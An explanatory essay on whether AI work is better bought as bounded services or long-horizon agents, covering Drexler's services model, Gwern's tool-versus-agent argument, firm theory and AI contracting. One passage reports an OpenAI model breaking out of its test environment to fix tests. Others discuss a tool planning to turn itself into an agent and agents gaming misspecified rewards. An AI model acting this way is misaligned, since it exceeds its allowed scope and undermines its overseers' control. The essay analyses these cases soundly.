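# Bounded Services or Long-Horizon Agents: How AI Capabilities Will Be Delivered

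## Bounded services, long-horizon agents and the cost of dividing work

Businesses buy work from AI systems in two broad forms. A bounded service does one specified task with limited resources and time, then stops. It might translate a document, read the total off an invoice or check a credit score. A long-horizon agent pursues a goal through many steps over hours or weeks, choosing the steps itself and acting with little supervision. The same large language model (a system trained on text, which can also operate other software) can be used in either. Which form suits a piece of work depends largely on whether it costs more to divide the work and combine the results or to trust one system with all of it.

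The term "AI service" has a fairly settled meaning, which goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. The discussion forum LessWrong defines it as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, and contrasts it with a general AI agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that services could supply everything people want from advanced AI, with agents as one class of product among many.

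"Agent" is harder to define, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues is much closer to the long-horizon agent. It describes a system whose actions keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour beforehand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Five slightly different dimensions are more useful for examining how vendors deliver AI work.

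| Dimension | Bounded service | Long-horizon agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the goal | One task, with a result the buyer can describe beforehand | An outcome that may call for many different tasks |
| Duration | Usually short, with a definite end | Hours, days or weeks, until the agent reaches the goal or someone stops it |
| Authority to act | Returns a result, or performs one kind of action | Works across several systems; may send messages, change records, spend money |
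| Memory between tasks | None, or a few stored settings | Notes on earlier work, which shape later work |
| Who breaks the work into steps | The developer or the buyer, in advance | The agent, as it goes |

These dimensions can vary independently. A research agent that reads for six hours but cannot send an email runs for a long time with little authority. A payment service has a narrow task, finishes quickly and keeps no memory, yet it moves real money. A bounded service can therefore still do harm, and many products fall between the two types in the table.

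### One month's accounts, done twice

Take a small wholesaler closing its books for September. The job has six steps:

1. collect the bank records
2. match payments to invoices
3. chase missing receipts
4. post the entries to the ledger
5. pay the suppliers
6. draft the report for the owner

Suppose the firm uses six services. One downloads the bank transactions. Another takes the transactions and a pile of invoices, and returns the pairs it matched and a list of the items left over. A third emails people for receipts, and so on. An orchestrator has to carry the results from each service to the next. The orchestrator is the person, program or agent that divides the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Here it might be a part-time bookkeeper.

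Suppose a payment of $1,150 arrives against an invoice for $1,200. The matching service sets it aside as unmatched and stops, as it was bought to do. The supplier had taken $50 off for a broken crate and said so in an email, but none of the six services reads that mailbox. The bookkeeper has to find the email, match the payment to the invoice, tell the posting service about the credit, and make sure the payment service does not send the supplier the "missing" $50. This work is part of the firm's coordination cost, which is everything it spends on making separate pieces of work fit together. That cost tends to rise with the number of handovers.

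With one agent, the owner writes "close September", hands over log-ins for the bank, the ledger and the mailbox, and sets a limit on payments. The agent comes across the same mismatch, searches the mail, finds the credit, posts it and carries on. In October it may remember that this supplier settles breakages by email. Avoiding handovers saves money, but it also removes chances for people to catch mistakes. If the agent misreads the email, the error goes into the ledger, the supplier's payment and the owner's report, with no handover at which a bookkeeper would have checked it.

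The agent's advantage with the broken crate comes from choosing its own steps, the last row of the table. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers by Anthropic's Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses this difference to separate agents from workflows. In a workflow, the model fills in steps that a programmer laid out in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs the process. It works in a loop, calling a tool (such as a database query), reading the result and using it to choose the next call, until the job is finished or it reaches a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

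A workflow can branch only where the programmer put a branch. An accounts workflow might send a reminder for each missing receipt, wait five days, and flag whatever is still missing, but it has no step for credits for broken crates if nobody thought of them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws on Russell and Norvig's definition, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it observes and learns. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and some designs fall between workflows and agents. Schluntz and Zhang describe one in which a central model decides how to divide the job as it runs and hands the parts to other models, instead of following a division written beforehand.

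They advise using the simplest design that works. Workflows give predictable results on well-defined tasks. Agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, but they cost more and can compound their own errors. Monthly accounts don't fit neatly into either category, because most of the transactions are routine and a few are not.

### How engineers build it and how vendors sell it

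A system can choose its own steps without the customer buying an agent. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from accounting software. Users have to click through several dialog boxes and menus to produce a financial report. The vendor then wraps the procedure in a single function that takes a start date and an end date. The function may still click through the same menus internally, but a customer who calls it sees a one-line service.

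Drexler pointed out that one can start with a desired behaviour and ask how to implement it, instead of starting with a complex system and asking how it will behave. A description of a service doesn't specify the system that provides it. Whether the system is bounded and whether the service being sold is bounded are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

Machine translation is a bounded service on both counts. The system takes in text, and its task ends when it returns the translation, no matter how much knowledge of the world it uses to translate well.

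Customer support often runs on an agent that the vendor sells by the result. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order and issues a refund, in whatever sequence the conversation requires. Schluntz and Zhang report that several companies charge only when the agent resolves the customer's problem. *Agentic Services Computing* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls an autonomous agent packaged and managed this way an "agentic service". According to the paper, the vendor's description of the service must cover not only inputs and outputs but also intent (which goals the agent accepts and what it claims it can do), state (what it remembers and how far it has got) and control (its tools, its permissions, and the points at which a person can step in).

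The reverse combination is a set of services that users may well mistake for one assistant. The user types into a single box, and a classifier behind it sends general questions, refund requests and technical problems to three separate processes, each with its own instructions. Schluntz and Zhang call this routing.

Finally, some vendors build an agent and offer it directly to customers, who bring the goals. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, mention two from OpenAI. Operator, released in January 2025, uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. Codex, released that May, carries out multi-step software engineering.

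The way engineers build the system largely determines how much coordination it needs, but who has to handle that coordination depends largely on how the vendor sells it. A vendor could offer the wholesaler "September closed, $300" and use one agent, six services or a room full of bookkeepers to do it. The vendor would then have to deal with the broken crate, whereas the wholesaler would have to deal with it after buying six separate services.

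### Coase, Williamson and the choice to make or buy

Economists have worried about a version of this problem since the 1930s. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets coordinate work so well. Economic theory held that prices direct production, yet inside a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, without any change in prices.

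Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. Buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. When they need something over a long period, they often cannot say in advance what they will want. An employment contract addresses all three problems by replacing many contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase called these expenses "marketing costs"; the phrase "transaction costs" does not appear in his 1937 article, as Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economists' work, points out.

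Management also has costs, which is why there is not just one enormous firm. Each additional transaction is harder to organise than the last, and managers of large firms put resources in the wrong places. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

Coase thought unspecified details mattered more in buying labour than in buying goods, since a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance. Asking a bounded service to "match these 400 transactions" resembles ordering goods, while asking a long-horizon agent to "close September" resembles hiring someone, because the owner states the limits (these accounts, payments up to $5,000) and leaves the rest open. The parallel is imperfect because the employer in Coase's firm fills in the details later, while the agent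 fills in most of them itself.

Coase did not specify clearly which transactions would be expensive. The American economist Oliver Williamson worked this out, mainly in the 1980s. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) lists his factors: people cannot foresee everything, they sometimes take advantage of each other, the future is uncertain, and some investments are worth much more with one particular partner than with anyone else. Transactions become expensive when these factors combine. Suppose the wholesaler spends a year teaching one vendor's matching service its product codes and its suppliers' odd habits. That effort is worth little with another vendor, and the contract cannot cover every contingency, so at renewal the vendor can raise the price by nearly as much as it would cost the wholesaler to start again. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm that fears it has a reason to do the work itself.

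Williamson predicted that firms would make what is specific to them and buy what is generic. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), research on business software broadly supports this, though the results also depend on how hard the work is to measure, how uncertain the technology is and how mature the vendors are. How often the transaction recurs also matters. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) notes that Williamson also allowed for hybrids between the market and the firm's own hierarchy. A long contract with one close supplier would be an ordinary example.

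The same reasoning applies to AI work because buyers face the same choice. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) observe that a customer who wants AI-supported accounting or legal work can build the capability, buy an integrated product, or assemble components from several providers. Few customers could build as well as a specialist, so the main choice was between the integrated product and the components. They argue that the integrated product was usually the better choice because connecting components, handling errors and reconciling data formats cost more than the premium on the finished product. For example, one component might write dates with the month first when the next requires the year first. Their argument is conceptual, but it will seem plausible to anyone who has tried to get two accounting programs to exchange data.

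Some of this cost has nothing to do with markets. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's question to the inside of an AI system by asking why, if competition between modules is useful, every parameter shouldn't be a separate competing module. Its answer is that running the competition uses computation, and with too many modules this overhead exceeds the benefit. Transaction cost is the part of coordination cost that comes from using a market, through searching, bargaining, contracting, monitoring and enforcing. If the wholesaler ran all six services on its own computers, it would have no vendor to bargain with, but it would still have to sort out the dates. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that replacing services with agents only relocates the old concerns of service engineering, and that someone must still find the right component,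 orchestrate it, set its policies and decide whether to trust it.

### Where the comparison with firms is loose

Coase and Williamson wrote about people, and much of the theory of the firm concerns how to get employees to work when they would rather not. Software has no wage to lose and no promotion to hope for. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers might design agents that do not shirk, which would remove much of the need for monitoring. But they also point out that developers train agents on rewards, which can no more cover every situation than contracts can, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimising. An agent rewarded for the number of receipts it collects might accept the wrong ones. The vendor also still has a profit motive. Opportunism therefore remains a problem, but threats and bonuses aimed at the agent will do little to reduce it.

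The other big difference is that AI agents can be copied. A firm that improves one agent can give the improvement to every copy, whereas training a bookkeeper improves only that bookkeeper. Information also passes between artificial agents far faster than between people, and Hadfield and Koh infer that the frictions that stop human firms from growing without end may not limit firms made of AI agents. They may be right, but the inference depends heavily on agents coordinating well, and they note that few evaluations exist of AI agents working together.

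Copies of an agent also share its faults. If ten firms use the same agent for bookkeeping, the copies are likely to misread the same kind of email in the same way, whereas ten human bookkeepers will misread different emails, and their errors will partly cancel out across the economy.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) locates Williamson's partner-specific investment in systems of record, the databases that a business treats as authoritative, such as its ledger. Because these are costly to switch, they can hold large parts of the work together even when separate modules carry out the tasks. An agent's memory could have a similar effect. A human bookkeeper who resigns takes her knowledge of the suppliers with her, but what an agent has learned about them is data that someone can copy, export or withhold. If the wholesaler holds that data, it can change vendors at modest cost, provided the next agent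 can use it. If the vendor holds it, the wholesaler is exposed to hold-up, and this exposure grows with every month the agent works.

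## The arguments for services and the arguments for agents

People argued about services and agents for years before any wholesaler could buy either to close its books. Most were concerned about safety and wanted to know whether a very capable AI system had to act on its own, pursuing goals that might drift from its owner's, or whether systems that did less could provide nearly the same benefits. The question is partly economic, because a safer design does little good if its users lose to competitors who chose the less safe one.

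### Advice or action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He thought a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, such as arriving early, but the tool then explains its calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, so Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. He expected tools to be extremely useful and much safer than agents.

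The independent researcher Gwern, who quotes this proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks users will drop tools for two reasons. The first is that people want things done. Someone trading stocks over a few microseconds wants the profit more than excellent advice about which stock to buy. The second is that a person who has to approve each action slows everything down. If a trading program and its human supervisor each account for half the time a decision takes, making the program faster can at most double the speed of decisions while the supervisor stays.

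The supervisor may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the machine suggested. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

This argument is strong for trading but much weaker for the wholesaler. The wholesaler's books are due in days, and a bookkeeper who spends an hour approving payments costs the firm an hour's pay. She may not catch any errors, however. The more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and someone who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a row is not really supervising.

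Gwern's other reason is that a system that can act also learns better, because it can choose what to study and how long to think about it. Suppose a program has to learn the amount above which the wholesaler's owner wants to sign a payment herself. The threshold lies somewhere between $0 and $10,000, and the program needs it to within $100. It would need on the order of 100 past payments picked at random, but only seven questions if it can choose which amounts to ask about, starting with $5,000 and halving the range with every answer. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

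That result comes from a toy problem, but the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a real example. It first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had not appeared in the human games.

However, most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a system. A translation program can learn which words to reread and how long to spend on a hard sentence and still be a bounded service. So this second reason explains well why developers let models learn to choose, but it gives customers much less reason to let an agent use their accounts for a month.

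Gwern also has a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to make up for the losses. In a ledger, exploring means posting some wrong entries, which few owners will accept.

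The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that when a tool is asked for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan can use the tool this way because the tool is one of those resources. A reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop has no reason to create something that never stops. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't rule out a plan that includes an agent.

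This is far-fetched as a forecast about scheming route planners. But the post includes a milder version that requires no scheming, in which people end up consulting the tool often and always following its advice. If a firm asks a program every morning which suppliers to pay, and always pays them, the program is in effect an agent that controls the firm's payments, only more slowly than if it had direct access to the bank account.

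The distinction between tools and agents also differs from the one between bounded services and long-horizon agents. The wholesaler's payment service is bounded, but it moves money without human approval, so it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and Gwern's argument against human approval doesn't apply to it. Even Karnofsky's sympathisers struggled to define the difference between tools and agents. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?*, a comment under his post, one of them admits that the more specific the distinction becomes, the less believable it is that nearly all powerful AIs will be tools.

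### Drexler's case for services

In his 2019 report, by contrast, Drexler allowed a service to act, and even to be an agent, as long as its task was bounded. He was arguing against the AGI agent, a single system with artificial general intelligence (the ability to do roughly any intellectual work) that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world.

He started from what buyers pay AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. They care how broad, good and reliable the service is, and how much time, money and effort it takes. No single service needs every ability. Customers will keep wanting new ones, but developing them is itself a series of tasks: defining the function, designing it, testing it, releasing it, collecting feedback and upgrading it. AI can take over more and more of these tasks. If development services can produce whatever service people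 ask for, then the services are generally intelligent as a collection, without any single agent having to be.

Drexler expected developers to reach broad competence by combining narrower skills, as they already did. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning, recognising speech and working out what the passenger meant. He argued that putting all of this inside one agent would not simplify it, because the agent would still need equivalents of every component and of the machinery that coordinates them, and these would be harder to see. Separate components also let developers test each one alone, compare rival versions, and use one system to check another's work for mistakes.

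He thinks people would keep the strategic decisions because competition gives them little incentive to hand them to AI. Basic research needs little human intervention because its results don't act on the world directly, so oversight doesn't slow it much. Applications need steering, but steering them towards what the customer wants is part of making a useful product.

He also thought that systems would mostly not learn individually. If a thousand cars send their experience to one developer, the developer gathers experience a thousand times as fast as from one car, and the shared costs are split a thousand ways. The developer can then test an update before any car receives it.

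Parts of Drexler's model are true by definition. He called it "comprehensive AI services" and wrote that "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. He wrote that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer something beyond the model has either misunderstood it or rejected it, for instance as infeasible. He counted agents as one class of service. He saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, included building dangerous agents among the possible services, and thought it likely that someone would build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it. The existence of a best-selling or dangerous agent is therefore not evidence against his model.

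What remains is a set of claims about cost, competition and training. These could turn out false.

| Drexler's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Combining services sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality | One system does a whole job better or more cheaply than the best combination of parts |
| Competition gives people little reason to transfer strategic decisions to AI | Firms that let AI choose their goals outcompete firms that don't |
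| Self-modifying agents have little practical value | Customers prefer products that rewrite themselves in use to products that the developer updates |
| Optimising a system for a bounded task narrows its behaviour | Harder training on a bounded task leads the system to do more outside it |

The efficiency claim is the one that matters most to anyone buying AI work. It is in effect a claim that coordination costs stay low enough, and Drexler supported it mainly by pointing to how software engineers already worked. He had no measurements of those costs.

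### How large are the natural pieces of work?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) collected objections from several readers of Drexler's report. One of them, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But Shah concluded from deep learning that end-to-end training works better wherever it is possible, so he expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build it.

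End-to-end training means training one network to go from the raw input to the final result, with no stages in between for engineers to design. This can preserve information that is lost between separate stages. For example, if a speech translation system transcribes the words, translates the text and reads it aloud, the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, which a single network can use to detect sarcasm.

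Drexler had allowed for end-to-end training of an individual service. Developers could train the whole speech translator this way and it would still be bounded. But if training across a boundary improves results, developers have a reason to remove that boundary, and then perhaps the next one, and it isn't obvious where they should stop.

Another safety researcher, Richard Ngo, argued that many complex tasks don't divide easily into separate parts. A lawyer who changes the definition of "delivery" on page 2 of a contract may also change who pays for a broken crate under a clause on page 19. If a separate service drafts each page, every page can be right on its own and the contract can still be wrong. Engineers call this coupling, which means that the correctness of one part depends on what happened in the others.

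Ngo also argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. If many services need the same faculties, he thought, merging them would be more efficient. He expected that a system would be very uncompetitive if people had to be able to understand each module's role and how the modules fit together.

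Drexler's framework treats coordination as another service, so a full set of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives the customer a seamless interface. This answers the objection that services can't do everything, but it is less convincing in the case of the contract. A coordinator that understands the document well enough to notice the problem on page 19 could probably have drafted the whole thing, so the other services would be worth using only if they were cheaper, faster or better at something in particular.

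Peter McCluskey worried that services would be slower than agents. To cure cancer, Drexler would have people divide the problem into narrower goals and check them. McCluskey, as quoted by Hanson, guessed that these checks would delay cures by hours to months compared with using an agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, though he found the cancer example uncomfortably close to one.

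High-frequency trading looks like such a case. Gwern argues that no profitable high-frequency trading firm can keep many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital, losses can mount before anyone works out what to do. But a program that trades in microseconds according to a fixed strategy is very narrow software, so speed can force people out of the loop even when nobody wants a system with open-ended goals.

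Hanson thought the underlying disagreement was about the size of "lumps", sets of tasks that would become much less efficient if split among several services. Drexler expected lumps to be small, while his critics expected some to be large. Hanson compared this to a firm's choice between making something itself and buying it, where smaller units tend to be more efficient unless the work needs tight coordination or is hard to put in a contract.

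He thought the critics were repeating an old mistake. Marx and Engels expected one firm to dominate each industry, which most scholars now think would not happen even without regulation. Newcomers to software also tend to overestimate how easily they can build large systems without structure. The warning is fair, but the limits on human firms may not apply to copies of one program.

Asking about lumps is especially useful because researchers can measure them, by giving the same job to one agent and to several services and comparing the results and costs. The answer will surely vary from job to job. Downloading bank records is easy to separate from matching payments, but the work on the contract can hardly be divided at all.

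### One model behind many services

In 2019 Drexler described researchers building a growing range of fairly narrow systems and combining them. Developers then found it cheaper to train one large model, called a foundation model, on very broad data and adapt it to particular tasks with a little more training or just written instructions.

In a hypothetical example, separate systems for 100 tasks would cost $50 million each to train, or $5 billion in all. A foundation model might cost $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task, or $1.1 billion in all. The 101st task would then cost $1 million instead of $50 million. This is why training a new system from scratch for every task is wasteful once training gets expensive. Automation may also come in bursts, rather than slowly and one task after another as some might expect of services, since a better foundation model can make many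 tasks cheap to automate at about the same time.

Specialisation survives because large models cost more to run than small ones. A firm that translates millions of product descriptions will want the smallest model that does the job acceptably. Other work, such as running a company, may need the most general model available.

Shared training removes an obstacle to agents, though it doesn't determine which form customers buy. When every ability needed its own system, building an agent with many abilities meant assembling many systems. Now one model learns many abilities, and a vendor has to do extra work to restrict it to one of them.

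Drexler has since moved some way towards his critics. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology could now translate, summarise, converse and write code. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build, and he accepted that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than a structured group of task-focused ones. But he now expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and eventually work much like general agents.

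### How the predictions have done

Gwern's commercial prediction has held up well, and the launches of Operator and Codex fit it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The page was written by people with a stake in this conclusion, as the book's title suggests, but the product launches are consistent with it.

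These products still work partly like the tool Karnofsky described. Codex can write a change to a program for a developer to read before accepting it, much as Google Maps shows a route and lets the user decide whether to take it, though Codex does much more work before showing its result. Gwern had acknowledged that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes might slow the adoption of agents.

The critics were right about the efficiency of training. One general model now does work that Drexler had assigned to many narrow ones, as Shah and Ngo would have expected. Drexler was closer on the efficiency of products, since agents still rely on separate services. They query databases, run searches and call payment systems that other people built, usually by sending text or commands that an engineer can read. Ngo's fear that understandable connections would be very uncompetitive has not come true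 so far.

Drexler's claim about strategic decisions has also held up, although it is a modest claim. The owner still decides to close September's books, and the developer still decides what the program is for. But agents constantly make smaller decisions, such as accepting a $50 credit for a broken crate. Handing over a thousand of these may matter more to a small firm than keeping the strategic decision.

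He was most clearly right about self-modification. Developers still usually train a model, test it and release it, and the model stays fixed while customers use it. Improvements come from the developer and reach everyone. An agent's memory is a partial exception, since its notes can change its behaviour while the model stays the same.

Drexler's claim about optimisation has fared worst. He wrote that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because strong optimisation discourages using resources on anything outside the task. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes a case in which o1, an OpenAI model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was working on its task, but the obstacle lay outside the area where its testers expected it to operate. A bounded goal doesn't by itself limit the means a system uses, and developers can only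 train a system to avoid side effects they have thought of. This is a single anecdote that advocates chose, but someone who accepted Drexler's claim would not have expected it.

### A world of tools and a world of agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tried to put a number on the economic pressure towards agents. He modelled an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme versions. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them completely and make more of itself. The two production functions differ by one term:

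Tool World: Y = Kᵅ (A × H)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ (A × (H + ωN))¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents at work, each of which does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The exponent α, capital's share of output, is 0.35. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and how many agents each unit can run. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware.

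Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World, agents do the research, each at least as well as a person.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no-AI economy = 1) |
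|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of extreme runs, some with an economy several orders of magnitude larger, pull that average up. Compounding the median growth rates over twenty years gives a ratio of only about 1.65, which is a better guide to a typical run. In roughly 2% of runs, Tool World finishes slightly ahead, because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

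To find out what drives the gap, Sytsma fitted a statistical model to the results, shuffled the values of one input at a time, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents that a unit of computing power can support mattered most, but the share of GDP spent on computing hardware and the agents' research skill also mattered a great deal.

Agents add little to growth while they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but a very large amount once they exceed 90%. Different passages of the report give the extra growth in the latter case as more than 15, at least 25, and more than 30 percentage points a year by 2045, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

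Sytsma also estimated that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the output lost through 2045, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe.

Most of the gap between Tool World and Agent World comes from letting AI substitute for people and outnumber them, which many small services could do as well as a few broad agents. The numbers therefore don't measure the value of long-horizon agents over bounded services. Tool World forbids AI to replace any worker, whereas Drexler's services routinely replace workers. A translation service that does a translator's whole job belongs in Agent World, however narrow its task. AI in Tool World also has no direct role in production and contributes only by helping researchers, so output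 there doesn't rise at all if a matching service lets a bookkeeper handle twice as many invoices.

Sytsma acknowledges the other simplifications. Agent World assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition causes no disruption. He also notes that treating AI and human labour as perfect substitutes may overstate growth by ignoring the cost of coordinating agents with one another. In the model, a million agents supply a million times the labour of one, with no time lost to coordination.

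## What buyers can specify in advance and how they pay

When the wholesaler's owner buys help with September's accounts, she has to decide how much to settle before the work begins. Herbert Simon modeled this choice in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). In a sales contract, the two sides agree on the action in advance, while in an employment contract the buyer pays for the authority to choose it later, within limits. Simon worked out when an employment contract is the better choice and where those limits should lie. As in the comparison with Coase, a bounded service resembles the sales contract and a long-horizon agent resembles the employment contract.

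### What flexibility is worth

Suppose the owner will need one of two jobs on the last day of the month, either chasing missing receipts or sorting out mismatched payments, but doesn't yet know which. To use invented numbers, the right job is worth $100 to her and the wrong one $40. If both are equally likely to be the right one, booking either today is worth $70 on average. An agent that waits to see which job is needed and then does it is worth $100, so the flexibility is worth buying if the added risk and expense cost her less than $30.

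If mismatched payments are the problem nine months out of ten, booking that job in advance is worth $94 on average, and the advantage of flexibility shrinks to $6. In general, flexibility is worth (1 − p)(R − W), where p is the probability that the more likely job is the right one, R is the value of the right job and W is the value of the wrong one.

This assumes that the agent always picks correctly. If it picks correctly with probability q, it beats the fixed job only when q is greater than p, even before counting any extra cost. An agent that picks correctly 80% of the time is worth $88, which is more than the fixed job's $70 in the unpredictable case but less than its $94 in the routine one. The owner might therefore sensibly buy a matching service for ordinary payments and give an agent only the payments left over.

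In Simon's setting, leaving the task open puts the worker at risk, because the employer may order something profitable for itself but very burdensome for the worker. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012) tested this in a laboratory in *Use and Abuse of Authority*. Players acting as employers offered workers a contract that either fixed the task or left it open, with three possible tasks. There were two equally likely situations, and a different task was efficient in each. The third task always brought the employer the most revenue, but it cost the worker so much that it was never efficient.

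The payoffs imply that the employer and worker together gain an average of 100 points if they fix the better of the two useful tasks in advance, 160 if the employer chooses well later, and 80 if the employer orders the costly task. Flexibility therefore increases the average joint gain unless employers order the costly task more than three-quarters of the time. When players could not recognise each other from one round to the next, employers ordered it about half the time, although they had nearly always announced that they wouldn't. Workers became wary, and the share of employment contracts fell to about 40%. When players could recognise each other, abuse was much rarer and employment contracts made up more than 80% of all contracts, because workers could leave employers who had exploited them.

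With AI, much of the risk shifts from the vendor to the buyer, because the agent makes most of the choices and the vendor decides how much computing power to spend on them. The vendor still bears risk under flat-fee plans, where customers have an incentive to hand over their most expensive work.

Repeat business should help here too, though mainly because the vendor fears losing a customer. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes contracts with the agent itself, covering its reputation, how long it stays in service and whether it keeps its memory. It concedes that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and treats this as something to measure.

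### Specifying a result instead of an action

The owner can also specify the result and leave the steps open. For example, she can ask for September's books to be closed with every payment matched or explained. She then needs a way to tell whether the work is done.

Programmers can often write tests for the behaviour they want. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes a system called TDAD, which turns a description of that behaviour into tests that an agent has to pass. Across four domains, the tests caught between 86% and 100% of deliberately planted faults. The paper argues that poor specification limits the reliability of AI-written software more than the models' ability does. It is a single author's review that draws partly on industry reports, so this claim is plausible but not well established.

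A program can only partly test a ledger. It can check that the closing balance matches the bank's, but if a customer pays $50 less than the invoiced amount, it can't tell whether that was an underpayment or an agreed credit unless it finds, for example, an email agreeing to a credit for a broken crate. This matters for pricing because a vendor can charge for a result only if both sides can tell whether it was achieved.

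### Who pays for failed attempts

AI vendors charge per user, per unit of computation or per outcome. The usual unit of computation is the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

| Basis of payment | Who bears the cost of failed attempts | What has to be measurable | What the vendor gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per user | The vendor pays for the computation, but the buyer pays the fee regardless | Number of users | Spending less on each answer |
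| Per token or action | The buyer | Tokens or actions | Using more of them |
| Per outcome | The vendor | Whether the outcome happened | Counting doubtful cases as successes and avoiding hard ones |

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) says that payment per token and subscriptions are still the two main pricing models, and that neither is designed to give vendors good incentives. A vendor paid per token gains when its agent is wordy. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds that the vendor also gains when the agent overthinks simple problems, or when the vendor secretly switches to a cheaper model. Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to do less than promised when the buyer cannot see the effort. A vendor with a reputation to protect may resist, but its customers will find it hard to tell. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) points out that a user who gets a poor answer can't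 know whether it was bad luck or deliberate degradation.

For a contract of fixed length, the cheapest way to secure high effort is to pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. Suppose a careful vendor completes 95% of tasks correctly and a careless one 80%. Over ten tasks, the careful vendor has a perfect record about 60% of the time and the careless one about 11%. This gap is much wider than on a single task, so the all-or-nothing payment rewards care far more strongly. But even the careful vendor would go unpaid about 40% of the time, and most AI services have no fixed end and let customers leave at any time. Paying for each successful task is a common alternative.

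Buyers can also inspect the work. According to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the moral hazard disappears if inspection is affordable and reveals which model the vendor used. *Teaming Up with AI* describes a contract that reduces inspection costs by using the length of an answer to decide whether to inspect further. Such contracts assume that the buyer writes the terms, but in much of the market the providers write them.

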